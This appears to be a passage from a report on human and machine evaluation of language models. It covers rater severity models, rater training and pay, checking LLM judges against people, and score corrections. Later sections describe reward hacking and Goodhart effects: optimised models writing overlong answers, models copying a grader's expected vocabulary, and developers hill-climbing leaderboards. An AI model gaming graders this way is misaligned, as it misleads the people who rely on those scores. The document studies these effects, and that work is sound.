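| Model X | 32 of 80 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48% |
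| Model Y | 4 of 20 (20%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 52% |

Model Y has the higher overall pass rate, although both raters passed a larger share of Model X's outputs. Y is ahead only because the more lenient rater graded most of its outputs.

The Rasch model removes this effect. X's odds of a pass are 2 to 3 with the harsh rater and 4 to 1 with the lenient one, six times higher. Y's odds are 1 to 4 and 3 to 2, also six times higher with the lenient rater. The raters therefore differ in severity by ln 6, or 1.79. If we place zero halfway between them, their severities are 0.90 and −0.90, and the fitted quality is 0.49 for X and −0.49 for Y. A rater of average severity would pass 62% of X's work and 38% of Y's.

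This works only because both raters marked both models. If the harsh rater had marked only X and the lenient one only Y, the pass rates would have been 40% and 60%, and nobody could have told whether the models or the raters caused the difference. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend designs with three to five raters per output and enough overlap to connect all the raters. Organisers could also give every rater the same mix of models, so that severity affects all the models about equally.

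Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to OpenAI's summarisation data, in which 15 raters scored summaries from 19 sources, including language models and human writers. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. One rater was unusually harsh and kept to the middle of the scale.

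This reordering is hard to interpret. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately, because they could not estimate a version that included every source, and separate fits do not necessarily share the same zero point. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

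The model can also show when a scale is faulty. Each higher grade should be harder to reach than the one before, so the thresholds should rise in order. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) studied a collection of 50,070 social media comments that people had rated for hatefulness. Its makers had reduced a five-point question about genocide to two points after finding that the human raters' thresholds were out of order. When nine language models rated comments on the original scales, their thresholds for a question about violence were also out of order, yet they agreed well on that question, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.758.

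Most versions of the Rasch model assume that a rater's severity stays constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lets severity and consistency drift over a series of ratings, but this requires more data from each rater.

### How much training and design help

Training had a modest effect in the study by Badawi and colleagues. After the workshop, the six remaining students matched the experts' answers 78.8% of the time, an average gain of 4.6 percentage points, with individual gains from 0.8 to 7.8 points. The study had no control group, and the two rounds used different conversations, so some of the gain could come from easier material. Each student gave 400 verdicts per round, but these covered only about five conversation turns.

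Writing the manual and calibrating the experts cost $2,500, and training the students cost another $1,500. Together these made up 38% of the $10,528 spent on human evaluation.

Much longer training can still fail to make raters consistent. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), linguistics students spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussions. Their agreement remained too low for the researchers to consider the labels reliable. A language model was more accurate than the students and about as accurate as a senior researcher, which suggests that experience helped where a semester of training did not. The researchers partly blame the design of their study, and all the raters were working in a second language.

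Raters may not see the guidelines. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues observed 20 raters in Popp and colleagues' study at Fraunhofer IIS. Definitions of the criteria appeared only when a rater hovered over a small icon, and clicking the icon made the page jump to the top. Many raters missed or ignored the definitions.

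The researchers then redesigned the screen for raters who scored one text at a time. They added an introductory page, kept the texts visible during scrolling and made the definitions easier to open. Five new raters chose the middle score 33 times out of 400, compared with 59 out of 400 for the five who had used the old screen. The researchers had also changed the labels on the scale, which could explain the drop. The intraclass correlation rose only from 0.965 to 0.975, and the printed confidence interval, from −0.18 to 0.26, can't be right because it contains neither figure. The clearest result is that the new raters took 16 minutes longer on average, mostly because they wrote fuller explanations.

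### Time, pay and fatigue

Careful raters still need time to apply what they have learned. In September 2025 the journalist Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian on contractors who rate Google's AI products. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reprinted the article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, one of Google's suppliers. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for specialists. Schmidt and colleagues paid their raters $35 an hour.

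One worker's time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, although she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. If a task contained two such responses, reading them would take about four minutes, and the time left for checking would have fallen from 26 minutes to 11. Another worker had less than a week of training. Managers first told her to put quality before speed, then questioned her about her productivity.

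Several reported practices work against calibration. Workers said their guidelines changed too quickly for them to rate consistently. From December 2024, they could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise and had to rate the parts they understood. When raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus, and one worker said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answers. Such meetings would raise the agreement rate without making the ratings more accurate.

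These accounts come from ten people and don't show how many ratings were wrong. Google said the ratings were one of many sources it used to measure its systems and did not directly affect its models. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

There is less evidence on fatigue. Some raters in Popp and colleagues' study admitted to skimming during long pairwise comparisons, but the study didn't measure how much their accuracy fell. Organisers could measure this by placing similar check items at the start and end of a session. They should also randomise the order of the models, so tired raters don't judge one model more often than another.

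### Raters who use AI

A rater under time pressure can also ask a language model for the verdict. If organisers then use that verdict to check a machine grader, they are partly comparing one machine with another. Hidden check items offer little protection, because a language model can usually answer easy questions correctly. Written explanations offer little protection either, because a model can produce them in seconds.

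Nobody knows how many of today's raters use AI to do their work. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. That estimate is old and comes from a small study of writing. Raters may be less tempted to use AI because a click takes little effort, but a click also leaves no text that researchers could check for signs of AI.

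The effect of AI suggestions is better documented. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* describes an experiment in which some raters saw a language model's suggested labels and others did not. The suggestions made raters more confident but not faster. Raters often accepted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Language models scored higher when evaluated against these labels than against labels from unaided raters. Raters who secretly consult a model may be influenced even more, since they have chosen to rely on it.

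Supervision is the most reliable safeguard. Mertsiotaki and colleagues had raters work in the institute's offices with a researcher present, which is practical for 20 raters but not for thousands.

### Should all raters share one standard?

Some researchers object that calibration removes differences worth keeping. If a workshop persuades all the raters to prefer brief answers, the final score will no longer reflect that many users like longer ones. Statistical correction can have the same effect. Suppose 70% of raters consistently prefer brief answers and 30% consistently prefer longer ones. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that one answer is correct, so it will treat the 30% as error-prone.

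*Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* uses a statistical model that sorts raters into groups with similar views of which texts are racist, then gives each text a separate severity score for each group. These scores show when groups judge the same text differently, which a single consensus label would hide.

The objection is much weaker for factual standards. If a reply gives the wrong dose of a drug, a rater who passes it is mistaken, and a wider range of raters will not make the reply safer. Training raters and giving them reference answers is appropriate here, as long as the experts who write the material are right.

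For matters of taste, organisers need raters who resemble the people the score is meant to represent. Suppose 60% of people under 40 prefer the brief note, but only 30% of older people do. If 80% of the raters are under 40, 54% of raters will prefer the brief note. If the product's users are evenly divided between the two age groups, only 45% of them prefer it. Organisers could correct this by recruiting more older raters or giving their verdicts more weight, but not by training the raters more.

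The same problem limits ProactBench's finding that raters preferred the rubric-guided replies 80% of the time. All the raters were native English speakers with degrees from three countries. They may have been good at checking whether a reply followed a rubric, but people elsewhere might find the same unrequested advice intrusive.

Many evaluations ask about facts and taste in a single question. A rater choosing the better of two medical replies has to weigh a wrong dose against a kind tone, and raters may weigh them differently. Organisers can ask clinicians to check the dose against a common standard and ask a representative group of patients to rate the tone. They must then decide how much each score should count, or publish the two scores separately.

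## Checking machine graders against people

Expert raters are expensive, and organisers can't always get them back. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, relied on human experts and warns that adding newer models will become infeasible without repeating the whole study, because the original experts move on. Many benchmarks therefore leave most of the grading to a machine and use people to check it.

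### The mixed pipeline

People first grade a sample of outputs. Developers tune the machine grader on part of the sample and test it on the rest. If its grades match people's closely enough, it grades all the other outputs, except for doubtful cases, which people grade.

Tuning can mean retraining the grader or rewriting its instructions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) did both in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, using datasets that recorded people's ratings but not their reasons. They had a language model reason through each item several times to reach a rating, and kept only the reasoning that ended in the human rating. They retrained some graders on this reasoning. For commercial models, which outsiders can't freely retrain, they had a language model turn the reasoning into more detailed guidelines. Both methods improved agreement with human ratings held back for testing. The reasoning may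 still differ from the raters' own, since a model can reach the same rating for another reason.

Comparing a grader with people can also show how fine a scale it can handle. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 marked answers out of ten. When compared with human scores, its marks separated only three levels of quality: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10.

Many machine graders are checked against people on only a small sample. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded answers to 615 questions, and three people marked ten of those answers. They finished before seeing the machine's grades, so they could not copy them. They then judged 96% of the machine's grades acceptable or mainly acceptable, but its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.54. With ten independent items, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1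 to 0.9.

The "human" scores used to check a machine grader sometimes come partly from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories in the test, and a model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39. Most of the reported agreement is therefore between machines, which the paper calls "a real weakness".

Doubtful cases are also difficult to find. Organisers can send people the outputs for which a grader gives different verdicts on repeated runs or states a probability near 50%. This misses the grader's confident errors, so people should also check a random sample of the other outputs.

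### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues used GPT-5 to build an automated grader for GDPval. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures use the same half-credit rule for ties.

The five-point gap looks small, but a high raw agreement rate is easy to reach here. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that experts give a model 60% losses, 10% ties and 30% wins. A program that always chose the professional, without opening a file, would score

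60% + 10%/2 = 65%.

If the real grader gives each verdict as often as the experts do, it would agree with them 55% of the time by chance. Its chance-corrected agreement with them is then (0.657 − 0.55) / 0.45 = 0.24, compared with 0.35 between experts. These figures are rough because the published rates average over several models with different win rates.

The 65.7% also excludes 12 of the 220 published tasks, which the grader often could not mark or was less likely to mark reliably. The grader has no internet access, can run only Python code, displays some fonts wrongly and struggles with sounds other than speech. It agrees with experts less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models favour their own answers. Using it to compare OpenAI's models with competitors' is therefore risky. OpenAI offers the grader to the public as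 a cheaper option, but does not consider it "a full substitute" for experts and still recommends human grading.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Comparing these two rates has since been a common way to check a grader. Human agreement seems a natural ceiling, because if two experts agree only 71% of the time, it seems unreasonable to expect a machine to agree with either of them more often.

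A machine can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer the same answer in every pair. Two raters picked at random will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a machine that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a random rater 80% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. A grader that reaches 68% could therefore still improve by 12 percentage points.

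Human agreement is also the wrong upper limit for a grader when raters make factual mistakes. A grader that catches every wrong drug dose should disagree with raters who miss some.

A machine grader can also reach the human level and still rank models less accurately than a panel of people. Averaging the panel's judgments reduces the effect of each person's errors, but a machine may repeat the same error throughout the benchmark. If it favours one company's style, grading more outputs won't correct the ranking.

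Comparing machine graders with people can be unfair if the two are measured against different references. On answers with checkable requirements, the machine graders that Mukherjee and colleagues tested correlated less with one person than two people did with each other (0.474). The machines' correlation rose to 0.519 when the reference was the average of three people. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would make the machines look better than people, even though only the reference changed.

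### Consistent graders and agreeing graders

Both graders in Tiwari's study, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored consistently but matched human ratings poorly. LLaMA-3-8B almost always repeated its own scores. Qwen2.5-7B gave identical scores in all three runs for 92.3% of the answers, yet its correlation with the human average was only 0.340. The nine people agreed almost perfectly, so noise in their scores can't explain the poor match.

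On a 100-point scale, LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's nearly 10. Subtracting those amounts would correct the averages but leave the answers ranked in the wrong order. Both graders are small and old, and they marked answers from GPT-2, a far weaker model, so current graders may do much better, but we couldn't tell whether they do from repeated runs.

Agreement among different machine graders isn't enough to validate them either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that their machine graders shared a standard that people did not. The gap was wider in a second dataset, which contained health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When graders chose the better of two answers, chance-corrected agreement was 0.445 between machines but only 0.128 between machines and people.

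Fine-tuning helped little. Before fine-tuning, three of the graders used a much narrower range of scores than people did. Fine-tuning widened their range to match, but their correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. A developer who looked only at the range of scores would have thought the fine-tuning had worked.

The business-case benchmark also used agreement among machine graders as evidence. Graders from three companies ranked its three main models in the same order, and the researchers concluded that the choice of grader makes no significant difference. On individual questions, however, the graders agreed on the ranking only 35% of the time. Averaging over 615 questions removed most of that noise, but it would not remove a preference that all three graders share.

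### Predicting how opinion will split

Most graders give a single verdict even when people would be divided. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained graders to predict the split instead. In one of their methods, the grader states a probability *p* that a rater will prefer answer B and receives the reward

1 − (*p* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the rater did prefer B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of raters prefer B, a prediction of 100% earns 0.70 on average, while a prediction of 70% earns 0.79, the highest possible. The grader therefore gains nothing from overstating its confidence.

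This method needs only one vote per pair of answers. Given 50,000 votes, collecting one on each of 50,000 pairs worked better than a second method that used ten on each of 5,000 pairs. Across their experiments, Li and colleagues reduced the squared error of the predictions by 18% to 51%.

However, the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen characters, so the graders learned the spread of another model's votes. On a separate dataset labelled by people, one grader agreed with the human labels 73% of the time. This tests only single verdicts, and it remains unclear how well these graders predict how real people would disagree.

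Accurate predictions would help organisers decide how to handle doubtful cases. If the grader predicts an even split, an expert can settle a question of fact, while organisers can report the split on a question of taste.

### Correcting for known error rates

A human-graded sample also lets organisers correct a machine's overall score. They need the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, and its specificity, the share of unacceptable outputs that it fails. People's verdicts decide which outputs are acceptable. The rate at which the machine passes outputs is then

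observed rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity).

The second part consists of unacceptable outputs that the machine wrongly passes. Rearranging gives

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to machine graders.

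Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 70% of a model's outputs. The true pass rate is

(0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.70 = 71%.

The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Of 1,000 outputs, about 714 are acceptable, and the grader wrongly fails 71 of them. It wrongly passes 57 of the other 286.

The same grader can greatly overstate a weaker model's score. If it passes 30% of the outputs, the true rate is only 0.10 / 0.70 = 14%. Without correction, the two models would appear 40 points apart, when the real gap is 57.

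The corrected score is uncertain because the error rates are estimates. If they come from 200 randomly chosen outputs, the 71% has a margin of error of about 6.6 points, even if the machine grades an unlimited number of outputs. Using only the human verdicts on those 200 outputs would have given a margin of 6.3 points, so the machine's grades did not make the estimate more precise.

The formula in Lee and colleagues implies that a grader that is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable outputs must be right at least 85% of the time for this method to beat the human verdicts alone. None of the seven graders they tested on Arena comparisons was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

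### When a new model changes the error rates

Organisers can save work by measuring the grader's error rates once and using them for every model, but this assumes that the rates are the same for all models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used error rates from 164 pairs of review comments to correct results for 65,704 pairs, and lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

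In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption with two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. The models answered multiple-choice biology questions, and Mistral Large judged their reasoning with the final answer removed. The answer key showed which answers were right.

| | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the grader | 0.988 | 0.746 |
| Specificity of the grader | 0.395 | 0.348 |
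| Rate at which the grader passed answers | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| True rate of correct answers | 71.8% | 76.6% |

If we correct Gemma's score with the error rates from Qwen's answers, we get

(0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / (0.988 + 0.395 − 1) = 0.094 / 0.383 = 25%.

The true figure is 76.6%, so the uncorrected score was much closer than the corrected one. In Fiedler's full analysis, Gemma's true lead of 4.8 points became a deficit of 33 points, and the confidence interval wrongly ruled out a lead.

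Gemma's own error rates did not solve the problem, because they gave an interval for its score from 0% to 100%. The interval was this wide because sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only about 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the estimates. When that number is zero, the grader passes good and bad answers at the same rate, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

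### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human verdicts and uses the machine to make the estimate more precise. The machine grades every output, people grade a random sample, and the estimate is

machine's pass rate on all outputs + (human pass rate − machine's pass rate) in the sample.

Suppose the machine passes 70% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 400, the machine passes 71% and people pass 73%, so the estimated pass rate for all 10,000 is 70% plus 2 points, or 72%. If the machine and people disagree on 10% of the sample, the margin of error is about 3.2 points. With the 400 human verdicts alone, it would be 4.4 points, and people would have to grade more than 700 outputs to get it down to 3.2 without the machine.

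If the machine and the people disagreed on 25% of the sample, the margin would be about 5 points, which is wider than the margin from the human verdicts alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore weights the machine's contribution to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a poor grader, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human verdicts.

PPI++ put Gemma ahead in Fiedler's biology test, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. PPI++ also generally needs human verdicts on every new model, so it saves less labour than reusing old error rates.

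The sample that people grade must represent all the outputs. If people grade only the doubtful cases, the machine grader will probably look less accurate than it is, and the adjustment will be wrong for the rest. Organisers can still sample doubtful cases more often if they know each output's chance of selection and weight the verdicts to compensate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to rankings in which earlier votes influence which models people compare next.

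### When developers train against the grader

Developers now use machine graders for training as well as evaluation. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the graders' verdicts help build reward models and filter training data. Training on these verdicts reinforces a bad answer that fools the grader as much as a good one, so the model may learn to produce more of both.

Suppose half of a model's outputs are acceptable, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, as before. It passes 55% of the outputs, and the formula correctly gives 50%. The developer then trains the model against the grader. Half the outputs are still acceptable, but the bad ones have become more convincing, and the grader's specificity on them falls to 0.6. It now passes 65%, and with the old error rates the formula gives

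(0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 64%.

The corrected score has risen by 14 points although the work is no better.

Using the grader to choose among drafts can have the same effect without any training. If an unacceptable draft has a 20% chance of passing, at least one of four such drafts will pass 59% of the time, provided the grader's errors are independent. Patwardhan and colleagues used a GPT-5 judge to choose the best of four attempts when they tried to improve GPT-5's work on GDPval. They measured the result with human preferences, which was safer than using their GPT-5-based grader, which might have made the same errors as the judge.

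Organisers therefore need new human verdicts on the trained model's outputs, because a second machine grader may miss the same errors as the first. They should also repeat the check when they replace the grader, since *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warns that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

The new sample must include enough bad outputs to measure specificity. With 100 bad outputs, a specificity of 0.6 has a margin of error of about ten points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 0.8. To find 100, people have to grade about 200 outputs if half of the model's outputs are bad, and about 1,000 if only a tenth are. Checking the grader therefore takes more human work as models improve.

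## How developers use human ratings to raise a score

Developers can train a model to score well with human raters, just as they can with a machine grader. They also use raters' reasons for rejecting an answer to find what to fix. This process can produce better answers or answers that merely suit the raters.

### The development loop

A developer collects human ratings, looks for the reasons its model loses, and makes a change, such as new training data, a new prompt or better tools. People then rate the model again.

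In the earlier example, model Y lost 210 of its 400 comparisons with model X. Suppose the company reads the raters' comments on those losses and finds 90 complaints about a missing detail. It could pay writers for a few hundred complete messages and train model Y on them, or instruct the model to check each message for missing details. New raters would then compare the revised model with X. If the comments had shown that raters liked friendly headings, the company could have trained or instructed the model to add them. That might have raised the score just as much, but the messages still wouldn't have told tenants when their water was coming back.

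Patwardhan and colleagues went through this loop with GDPval, using software to group the experts' written reasons for preferring or rejecting each deliverable. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed instructions, and Gemini and Grok often promised files but didn't supply them. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors.

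The researchers then prompted GPT-5 to check its work, look at its files as images, avoid unusual characters and write less. It visually inspected its deliverables in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the rate of serious PowerPoint errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

This was a real improvement, since any client would rather have a readable PDF. How large it would be on new work is less certain, because experts graded only the 220 published tasks, the same ones that had revealed the faults. The researchers describe the prompt as general and not fitted to any one question, and they could have checked this on some of the 1,100 unpublished tasks. The result also complicates comparisons between companies, because the researchers tuned a prompt only for GPT-5, and a rival model might have gained as much from one aimed at its own faults.

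### xAI's contractors

A developer can also commission training data to raise its score on one leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes WebDev Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes on websites that models build for them. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had used contractors to raise its model Grok 3's position on this leaderboard. According to AI CERTs' *Grok 3 Overtakes Coding Leaderboards Amid Benchmark Scrutiny*, a second-hand account, Scale AI's contractor platform Outlier allegedly supplied prompts that resembled WebDev Arena's.

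Critics called this "hillclimbing", meaning repeated changes that each raise a score slightly. LMArena's chief executive replied that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model. Sara Hooker, who worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of Arena, countered that the prestige of leaderboards may distort progress.

Both could be right, because practice at building websites should produce better websites, but practice aimed at Arena's voters may also teach a model what looks good in a quick comparison. AI CERTs gives no scores from before and after the contractors' work, so its account doesn't show whether the work helped Grok.

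### What Arena shares and sells

Under its April 2026 policy, when Arena tests an unreleased model, it gives the developer conversation data to help improve the model, after using software to remove personal details. Developers also see the prompts that Arena sends to models on their own servers. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at the developer Cohere, studied 197,217 conversations that Cohere had received this way.

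A developer whose models appear more often in Arena's comparisons learns more about what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues used each company's share of comparisons to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and that 41 fully open-source models had together received 8.9%.

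In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of comparisons and that the critics had left out models such as Llama. The critics' shares for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about which models to call open.

Since September 2025 Arena has also sold evaluations. According to LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, customers receive detailed results based on visitors' feedback, along with samples of that feedback and guaranteed delivery times. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported annualised revenue of more than $30 million from the service in December 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had reached $100 million by June 2026. These figures project recent sales over a full year, and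 the income may not recur because, as Arena's chief executive acknowledges, customers pay for what they use.

Developers buy Arena's evaluations to learn where their models are weak. According to the company's press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, OpenAI, Google and xAI use the evaluations to improve their models, partly to suit users' preferences. Arena earns income, and its visitors get to try new models.

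Arena sells information that helps developers optimise for its voters, so it has little commercial reason to discourage them from doing so. This would be true even if Arena were neutral. It promises to evaluate every public model in the same way, whatever its commercial interests, and it has a good reason to keep that promise, because a leaderboard that favoured paying customers would soon be worth little to them.

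### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, which often occur together.

**Regressional.** Choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a developer keeps the training answers that raters scored highest. If the errors are independent of quality and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

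average + (score − average) × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors),

assuming the errors average zero. If the two variances are equal, answers that scored 20 points above average are on average only 10 points better. The developer still gains, but only half as much as the scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable, since every practical measure contains some error.

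**Extremal.** A relationship that holds for ordinary answers can break down for unusual ones. Raters may prefer a 200-word answer to a 50-word one because it is more complete. If a developer concludes that longer is always better, its model may write 2,000 words where 200 would do. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report seeing optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

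Careful research tends to make an answer both more accurate and richer in citations, so citations are a sign of accuracy even though they don't cause it. If a developer trains its model to add citations without doing more research, raters may be more impressed, but the answers will be no more accurate.

In the adversarial case, someone whose aims differ from the organisers' can exploit the measure. Arena's organisers want to find the models people prefer, but a developer may simply want first place and arrange dishonest votes to get it.

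### Pushing up a learned score

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how far a developer can raise a learned preference score before true quality begins to fall. Having people judge every version would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

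One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. At first, the gold score rose along with the small model's score. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising but the gold score fell. The gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α describes the early gain and β the later damage. The gold score is highest when d = α/(2β).

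With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer who watched only the learned score would keep going past 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

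For reinforcement learning, the curve was R = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model has learned to judge. They do so because ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Under the regressional formula, expected quality always rises with the score, though by less than the score suggests.

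New human ratings should help with this problem. If a developer divides the same total change into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers didn't test. Using more rounds also doesn't change the regressional loss.

This experiment leaves out a further problem with optimising for human verdicts, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Human raters can be wrong about which answer is better, and even a reward model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

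### What later studies added

The curve also appears in some newer methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes.

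A decline is still not inevitable, because it depends on whether the grader's errors favour the kinds of answers that optimisation produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a grader that adds the same number of points to every answer. This makes the scores wrong but leaves the ranking perfect, so choosing the highest-scoring answer can do no harm. The paper also cites an experiment by Wahi in which a change of prompt raised a model's score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

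A few answers that completely fool a grader can do more harm than many small misjudgements. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals true quality plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the Goodhart effect is weak. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top scores.

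More comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the best true gain a developer can get from M comparisons when the model may move only a limited distance from its starting point. If K is that limit, again measured as KL divergence, the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

When the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, increasing it from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the gain by only about 41%. The formula also implies that a developer should let the model move further only as the logarithm of M grows. Moving further than the data support risks the decline that Gao and colleagues found.

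Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 1,000 prompts from Arena and up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain. A simple logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence of diminishing returns than of the square root. The pattern persisted when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels, but they have not tested it with human verdicts.

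### A test for overfitting

Developers can't observe true quality directly, but they can check whether a gain on a benchmark carries over to new tests. If a change raises the benchmark score more than it raises scores on new tests of the same ability, the developer has overfitted to the benchmark.

Suppose a company tunes its model on the comments from a letter-writing benchmark. It then tests the old and new versions on the benchmark's prompts and on new letter-writing prompts with new raters.

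| | Win rate before | Win rate after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Fresh prompts | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

The model has improved, but 7 of the 12 points did not carry over. If each win rate comes from 400 separate comparisons, the margin of error for the difference between the two gains is about 10 points, so chance could explain the 7-point difference. With 2,000 comparisons each, the margin falls to about 4.4 points, and the difference is good evidence of overfitting.

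The fresh test should measure the same ability but change whatever the developer could have exploited, especially the prompts and the raters. A model that gets better at writing letters but not at chemistry has specialised, which isn't the same as overfitting. As with InstructGPT, new raters from the same source may share the old raters' tastes, so the company would also need to use a different group of raters or check something else, such as whether the letters contain the right facts.

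### Training on Arena's data

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain from Arena's data. They further trained a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters on three different mixtures of data, using the same amount of training for each. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the mixtures, and the rest came from Cohere's own training sets.

They tested the three resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena's visitors. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

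| Share of data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
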